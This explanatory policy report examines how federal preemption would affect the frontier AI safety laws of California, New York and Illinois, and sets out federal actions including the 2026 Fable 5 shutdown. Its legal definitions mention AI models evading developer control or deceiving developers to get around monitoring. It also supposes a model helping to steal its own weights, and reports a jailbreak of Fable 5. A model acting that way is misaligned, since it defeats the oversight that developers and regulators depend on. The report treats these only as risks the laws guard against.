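# What federal preemption would mean for frontier AI safety regulation

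## What preemption is and which frontier AI laws it would reach

Federal preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Federal statutes routinely limit what states can require of airlines, banks, drug makers and carmakers. Preemption has been a recurring question in AI policy since 2025, because California, New York and Illinois now regulate the developers of the most capable AI models and Congress has passed no comparable law. The state laws require those developers to publish how they handle the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents. Members of Congress and the White House have made a series of proposals to override state AI laws, only some of which would set a federal rule in their place.

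### How federal law displaces state law

The power to preempt state law comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it. Courts treat a federal statute as displacing only the state law that Congress meant to displace, and they look for that intent mainly in the statute's text, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress.

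In express preemption, Congress writes a clause specifying which state laws it overrides. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop a state from enforcing its guidelines on airfare advertising. The clause is strong but fairly narrow. Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that it left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing.

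Congress can also displace state law without saying so. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law. The Supreme Court's example is a federal law that bans the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that bans those with less than 8%. Grocers could not legally sell any avocados, so the state law would give way. Conflict preemption also covers state laws that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could comply with both laws, but this branch is much harder to predict. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room even for complementary rules, and nuclear safety is the usual example.

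How far a federal AI bill would limit state law depends largely on whether its rule is a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does. For example, federal car safety regulations once let manufacturers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, and the Supreme Court held that people could not use state law to sue Honda for designing a car without a driver's airbag. A floor, such as the federal minimum wage, lets states require more but not less. The federal rate is $7.25 an hour, and a worker covered by both federal and state law gets whichever rate is higher, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *What is the federal minimum wage?*

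In the airbag case, the Court found that the car safety statute's express preemption clause did not cover the lawsuits, but it blocked them anyway because they interfered with a federal goal. In a later case about seatbelts, the Court let a similar suit go ahead because it found that giving manufacturers a choice was not an important aim of that particular regulation. A federal AI law could therefore end state duties that its preemption clause doesn't mention, and lawyers might not know which ones until a court ruled. Congress can reduce this uncertainty with a savings clause, which shields listed kinds of state law. In AI proposals, such a clause often protects generally applicable laws, meaning those not specific to AI, such as fraud or negligence law.

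The general arguments for and against preemption predate their application to AI. The case for it rests on uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Adkins and colleagues list three arguments against it: the value of policy experiments, the closer accountability of state governments, and the role of state courts in compensating injured people.

### The models and risks that the state laws cover

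The central definitions are almost word for word the same in all three state laws, which are California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar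 year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number of such companies at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The threshold came from a federal order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in state bills to that order. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Counting operations is practical because a developer can estimate before training starts whether a run will cross the threshold, though models do not suddenly become dangerous at either number.

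Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must weigh that kind of early certainty when it reviews the definitions, which it has to do by January 1, 2027 and every year after. The department must also consider how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Its recommendations must align with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of the California act.

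The threshold's weakness is that computing power is only a proxy for danger. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Brookings also reports a worry that companies will keep their models just under the threshold.

"Catastrophic risk" is a good deal narrower in these laws than in ordinary speech. It means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, with a frontier model playing a material part in the harm. The incident must also take one of these forms:

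- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. All the harm must arise from a single incident, so ten thousand small frauds would not qualify. Biased hiring software and chatbots that harm children are also outside the definition, unless they cause damage on this scale in one of the listed ways. Other state laws address those problems, and a broadly worded preemption clause would reach those laws too.

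### The three state laws and their neighbors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and was the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

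New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that she signed separately on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and borrows much of California's language, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

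Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, which adds a yearly independent audit, into law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor don't take effect until January 1, 2028.

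Supporters of preemption complain of a patchwork of state laws, but lawyers disagree about whether these three laws form one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonized and says they have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in all three states. Wiley's alert, written before Illinois acted, describes New York's version as another unique state standard. The first view is plainly right about the definitions. The laws differ in their deadlines, filings and audits, and a company with a competent legal department could probably comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point.

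Preemption could reach beyond these three states. Connecticut enacted whistleblower protections that use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and its ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026. CSIS also counted frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that were at earlier stages in mid-2026. A federal law that barred future state rules as well as existing ones would stop those bills.

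### The preemption proposals since May 2025

The first serious attempt at federal preemption was a moratorium, a temporary ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed as part of its 2025 budget bill. After the moratorium failed, President Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

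In 2026, federal lawmakers turned to bills that pair preemption with federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act in June. In July, they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. None of the leading federal proposals was law when the news site Transformer surveyed them on December 4, 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

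| Date | Proposal | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on enforcing nearly all state AI laws, in the House budget bill | The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, after negotiators had cut it to five years |
| July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan, which advised limiting some federal AI funding to states with onerous AI rules | Displaced no state law; the December 2025 order took up the funding idea |
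| November 20, 2025 | Attempt by congressional Republicans to add preemption to the annual defense bill | Failed; the White House was still asking Congress for preemption in March 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive order setting up a task force to sue states over their AI laws | No federal challenge to the California or New York frontier law by July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations for a light-touch federal law that preempts state AI laws | Not binding; Congress had not enacted such a law by early December 2026 |
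| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Obernolte and Trahan followed it with the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later |
| July 23, 2026 | July FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Not law; Trahan put out a different version in November |
| November 19, 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, which keeps stronger state laws | Not law by December 4, 2026 |
| By December 4, 2026 | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, which also keep stronger state laws | Neither was law by that date |

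### Three questions to ask of any proposal

Each proposal's effect on the state laws depends on which state duties it names, what federal duty replaces them, and when each change happens. Little of this is clear from the proposals' titles.

Small differences in a preemption clause's wording can decide which state duties it overrides. The 2025 moratorium would have covered state laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with a few exceptions. That would have included all the frontier laws and many others. A clause that named only transparency duties might not affect California's whistleblower protections, because they are separate provisions in the state's Labor Code. Some federal statutes bar any state requirement "in addition to, or different than" the federal one. Such a clause in the meat inspection law overrode California's slaughterhouse rules, even though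 slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules. But the Supreme Court has read two other statutes with this wording to allow state requirements that match the federal ones, and to let states award damages for violating them. A state frontier law that closely copied the federal one might survive on the same reasoning.

Bullock argues that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the new federal policy, perhaps one to one, so that federal law displaces a state duty only where it provides a counterpart. Under this approach, a federal law with whistleblower protections and transparency duties for frontier developers would displace state whistleblower and transparency laws for those developers, but not state rules on self-driving cars.

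He does not claim that Congress must always regulate wherever it preempts state law. The airline law deliberately replaced state control of fares with competition, but in a small and well-understood area after decades of experience. He also grants that frontier AI is largely a matter of interstate commerce, which the federal government would ideally regulate, and that early state rules can lock in bad choices. His evidence is mostly historical and cannot prove that one-to-one preemption is best for AI, but it does give a workable measure for comparing bills. That measure matters because the White House's own arrangement for frontier models is voluntary. Under a June 2026 order, companies can choose whether to give the government access to their models before release.

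The timing of preemption deserves more attention than it gets. The federal railroad safety law lets states regulate until Washington issues a rule "covering" the same subject, and the Supreme Court reads that word strictly. Federal speed limits preempted state lawsuits over a train's speed, but federal rules on crossings did not preempt lawsuits over inadequate warning devices. Under a clause like this, state rules stay in force until federal rules replace them. By contrast, a bill that cancels state duties as soon as the president signs it, but gives an agency a year or two to write the federal rules, leaves developers with no binding duty in the meantime. Preemption could also arrive before a state duty takes effect. Illinois's audit requirement begins only in 2028, so a federal law that overrode it during 2027 would end the country's first mandatory frontier AI audits before any took place.

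## Where rules on catastrophic AI risk have been made since 2023

Both the states and the federal government have made rules on catastrophic AI risk since 2023. Opponents of preemption often argue that overriding state law would remove most of these rules. That is true of the statutes, since Congress has enacted no frontier AI safety law. But a president imposed the first binding duty on frontier developers, in 2023, and in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline, which no state has tried to do to any developer.

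### Federal promises, orders and bills before 2026

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models before release, using both their own staff and outside experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on much the same issues came into force. No statute backed the promises, so a company that broke them risked little beyond embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived consumers.

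President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, created a binding reporting requirement. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the security around the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

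The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). From then until SB 53 took effect almost a year later, no American law placed a duty specifically on frontier developers.

The Biden administration also set up a testing body in the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to compel them.

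Congress had several chances to write more durable rules. CSIS notes that OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created a Commerce Department office to review frontier models for weapons and cyber risks before release. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing program. Neither bill became law.

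### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first bill in any state or in Congress to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and it was far more demanding than anything states have since enacted. It would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", and required them to build in a way to shut a model down completely. Cloud computing companies would have had to monitor their customers' AI work.

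Critics objected to each of these provisions. They questioned how the shutdown requirement would apply to open-source models, since a developer can't recall a model once other people have copies. They saw the monitoring requirement as surveillance and as a way to force companies to share business information with competitors. They also thought the fixed computing threshold would become outdated, covering routine work while missing smaller models trained more efficiently.

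Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he took up the last of these complaints, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. But he rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act.

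Newsom also commissioned a group of academics to advise on what should come next. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, was not binding, but it gave legislators a less contentious starting point. It emphasized transparency and recommended evaluation by outside experts, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. The following month Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it that September. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold that critics had attacked in SB 1047 but requires much less of the companies above it.

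New York, too, ended up with a milder law than the one its legislature had first passed. States have kept experimenting mainly with outside audits. According to CSIS, California legislators added mandatory audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote, and opponents got the same requirement removed from an early version of RAISE. Illinois put an audit requirement into SB 315 in 2026 and kept it.

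Other states have gone less far. Michigan's HB 4668, which the Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, would also require yearly audits. Its threshold is based on spending instead of computing power, and it would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million in total on training and at least $5 million on a single model. In mid-2026 it was not close to passing. Massachusetts' S. 2630, also pending then, would leave audits optional. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed an AI bill in 2025, but it dealt with bias in decisions such as hiring and lending and did not address catastrophic risk.

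CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while those close to what leading companies already do have become law. The record so far supports this. The states have turned voluntary practices into legal duties, which matters if a company is tempted to stop following them. But except for Illinois's audits, the states have required little of leading developers that those developers had not already said they would do.

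### Federal executive action in 2026

For its first fifteen months, the Trump administration opposed state AI laws and offered little in their place. Its position shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, talked about an order that would allow such models to be released to the public only after they had been "proven safe".

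The order that Trump signed on June 2, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much weaker. It instructs federal agencies and imposes no duty on developers. The National Security Agency is to use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so the order leaves out biological weapons and much else that the state laws cover.

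The agencies had until August 1 to design this voluntary framework. In September, a group of organizations was still asking the White House to publish it, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

On June 12, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration in effect imposed a license on one company. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the generally available model Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

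The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) that made a cyberweapon usable. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied with the directive but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

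This directive was certainly binding. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it now needs a license to export something. The department had sent such letters before, mostly about chips and weapons-related goods, but Just Security, a law and policy site, called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter's legality is much less clear. Rozenshtein, writing before it became public, thought the legal basis plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written with access to the letter, is more skeptical. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a listed set of countries, but it covered foreign nationals from every country. Users who query a model receive answers but never see its weights or source code, so it is doubtful that the company has exported the technology at all.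 The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument.

The Commerce Department withdrew the license requirement in a letter dated June 30, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organizations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so they give the next company no guidance. OpenAI also faced informal pressure. In the same month, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers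 after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

In September the administration went back to voluntary agreements. On September 29 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology companies signed a separate accord with the White House (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the work. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from that date to advise on how the government should handle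 AI (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

On December 3, the task force and the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline. The companies are due to hire auditors a year before Illinois's audit duty begins, but nobody can penalize a company that hires one late or ignores the auditor's findings. Microsoft, which Brookings expects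 the state laws to cover, is not a signatory.

| Date | Measure | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | No |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Yes, to report on their largest models, until January 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | No; Newsom vetoed it |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
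| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 1, 2027 |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order on voluntary model testing | No; it instructs federal agencies |
| June 12, 2026 | Export-control letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, but only Anthropic, and for 18 days |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, mostly from January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| September 2026 | White House accord, with deadlines added in December | No |

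### Statutes, the power to stop a model, and expertise

The states have been the "main venue" if the measure is binding statutes written for catastrophic AI risk, because they have enacted all of them. But only California's was in force by early December 2026, so the states have led in operating law for less than a year. The European Union's AI Act also binds the same companies when they offer their models in Europe, and CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law.

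The power to stop a model is almost entirely federal. None of the three state laws requires developers to get approval before release. New York's RAISE Act came closest. As passed, it would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, but the amendments removed the ban. The Fable 5 episode showed that the federal government can cut off access to a model worldwide within hours, but also that its existing tools are poorly suited to doing so. The government used a trade law, gave no public evidence and offered no clear route of appeal. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The Atlantic Council suggests that the Commerce Department should act only on a written finding from CAISI, and that emergency orders should expire after 30 days unless the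 government renews them with new evidence. Such a process would need an act of Congress to last beyond one administration, but Congress would not have to override any state law to create it.

The federal case is strongest on technical capacity. The NSA can run classified tests of cyber capabilities, which no state agency could do, and CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Bullock (2026) makes the fullest argument from this advantage in *Congress Should Do Something*, warning that advanced AI may have grave consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, Bullock argues, the country may need serious regulation, and only the federal government could carry it out, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and is the only body under the Constitution that can realistically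 be trusted with high-stakes national security work. Since such expertise takes years to build, Bullock concludes that the government should start building it now.

Bullock's best evidence concerns audits. SB 315 requires Illinois's auditors to be competent and to follow generally accepted standards, but it doesn't explicitly give any state agency the power to write more detailed rules. The companies choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for the work. He finds a similar weakness in California, where xAI meets SB 53's requirements with a safety framework that describes its practices only in cursory and general terms. New York's financial regulator has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that it could supervise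 California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

This is a prediction about Illinois, since no audits have taken place there, but the incentive he describes is real. It applies at least as much to the White House accord, under which companies also hire their own auditors and no law sets standards for the audits.

Since 2023, legislation on catastrophic AI risk has come from the states rather than Congress. SB 1047's supporters argued in 2024 that California should put guardrails on AI if Congress wasn't going to. Nearly two years then passed without federal action on frontier legislation before the June 2026 draft. State laws have also shaped the federal proposals by giving drafters text to work from. Bullock observes that the Great American AI Act takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

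Federal capacity is also partly hypothetical. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council described CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns, but argues that Congress should create the legal powers anyway so that they are ready if the politics change. That seems right, but Congress could build federal capacity while leaving state duties in place. CAISI has been testing models by agreement the whole time SB 53 has been in force. Bullock favors a federal frontier law but thinks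 the June draft, as written, would do more harm than good because it would preempt too much state law.

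## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

A federal law that preempted the three state frontier AI laws would remove a fairly short list of duties, most of which appear in all three. The laws are the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the final text of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315.

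A hypothetical developer offers one model in all three states. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $800 million in revenue in 2026, so it is a large frontier developer under each law. On March 1, 2027, it discovers that someone has stolen the model's weights.

| Duty | Revenue threshold | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
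| Start date | n/a | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with two exceptions below |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Over $500 million | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Publish basic facts about each new model in a transparency report | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Over $500 million | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
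| Report critical safety incidents | None | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Warn an appropriate authority if an incident poses imminent danger | None | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Over $500 million | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, if the office agrees to the other schedule | The same, if the agency agrees to the other schedule |
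| Hire an independent auditor | Over $500 million | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| File ownership and contact details and pay a share of the state's costs | Over $500 million | No | Yes, with renewal every two years | Yes, with renewal every year |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine for breaking these duties | Over $500 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
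| Who can sue for that fine | n/a | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Duties that a developer can meet by following an approved federal standard | n/a | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act |

A competitor with the same model but only $400 million in revenue would still have to publish the basic facts and report incidents. It would face no fine under these acts for failing to do so, however, because the fines in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. California and Illinois also protect certain safety employees who report dangers, but New York's amended act does not.

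### Frameworks and transparency reports

A frontier AI framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. California's legislature made frameworks mandatory because some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

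A large frontier developer is legally required to follow its own framework. Suppose the developer in the example had promised in its framework that no employee acting alone could copy the weights, and an employee acting alone stole them. The attorneys general of California and New York could seek a fine for the broken promise even if the theft harmed nobody. The Illinois attorney general could not, because that state's framework duty doesn't begin until 2028.

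Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but none of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. The laws don't specify how much risk is too much, which tests to run, or when a developer should hold back a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

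The more specific a developer's promises are, the more ways it can break the law, so a cautious legal department will prefer vague ones. A developer can also drop a promise it regrets, as long as it publishes its reasons. New York's law goes a little further than the others. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require them only to describe how they "approach" it. New York's new office can also write rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring more reporting. Those powers could eventually produce fuller frameworks, but they don't allow the office to reject a framework because its safeguards are weak.

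Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report only has to give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

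Developers may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Reporting the stolen weights

All three laws define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
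- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

Under this definition, none of the three states requires the theft in the example to be reported unless someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. This is true even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because "catastrophic risk" covers harm from what a model does, not from what people do to it. The theft might have to be reported if the model had helped to steal its own weights by deceiving its developer, since the fourth category does not require an injury.

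California's legislature deliberately chose to count certain kinds of incident only if they resulted in harm. The Assembly committee listed this limit among the amendments that narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. It spares developers from reporting every minor intrusion, but it makes little sense for stolen weights, because a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt.

Now suppose the developer also learns on March 1 that the thieves used the model to disable a hospital's computers and a patient was injured. The theft is now a critical safety incident. The developer must report it in New York and Illinois within 72 hours, by March 4, and in California within 15 days, by March 16. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, by March 2. Read literally,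 even this emergency rule applies only after the theft has injured someone, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it starts as soon as the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't delay its report by investigating until it is certain.

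A developer that fails to report in all three states risks a fine of up to $1 million in each, or $3 million in total. The maximum rises to $7 million if it has already violated the New York and Illinois laws, which is less than 1% of its annual revenue. An attorney general might find further violations, for example if the developer also missed the 24-hour deadline or made misleading statements about its safeguards, but these are still small sums for a company of this size. California's legislature cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million before passing the bill. The publicity from a state lawsuit would probably worry most developers more than the fine.

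### Internal use, audits and company filings

Transparency reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. A developer could use a dangerous model inside the company for months before then, so the laws separately require large frontier developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made assessments of internal models public. The final version keeps them confidential, and New York and Illinois also exempt them from public records requests.

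Under the Illinois act, an auditor must have access to unredacted materials and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's results.

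These audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. In the example, an auditor could discover that the company had never imposed its promised limits on copying weights. But the auditor's main task is to compare the developer's conduct with its promises. The act does not require an assessment of whether those promises would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and the required audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section.

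New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a public company need only name owners of 50% or more. Each company must also provide three contacts for government inquiries. Missing or false filings can cost $1,000 a day. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement. In practice, this requirement is closer to registration than licensing, because neither act makes a company pass a safety test before it can file.

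### How the state laws defer to federal rules

SB 53 allows a federal standard to replace its incident reporting rules. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California.

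A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES. It then complies with California's incident reporting section by meeting the federal standard, and violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard is no longer equivalent.

Under this arrangement, California decides whether the federal standard is good enough and can still enforce it. Preemption would take away both powers. SB 53 could make a voluntary federal standard binding on developers that choose to use it, because guidance documents qualify. The arrangement does not cover frameworks, transparency reports or summaries about internal use.

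New York copied this clause but added that developers must send the state a copy of any federal incident report at the same time. Illinois instead requires its emergency management agency to designate federal standards that qualify, and a developer that follows one counts as complying with the entire act. But it is harder for a federal standard to qualify in Illinois, because it must also address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require equivalent independent audits. This fits with Governor Pritzker's argument before signing the bill, reported by the Daily Herald, that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

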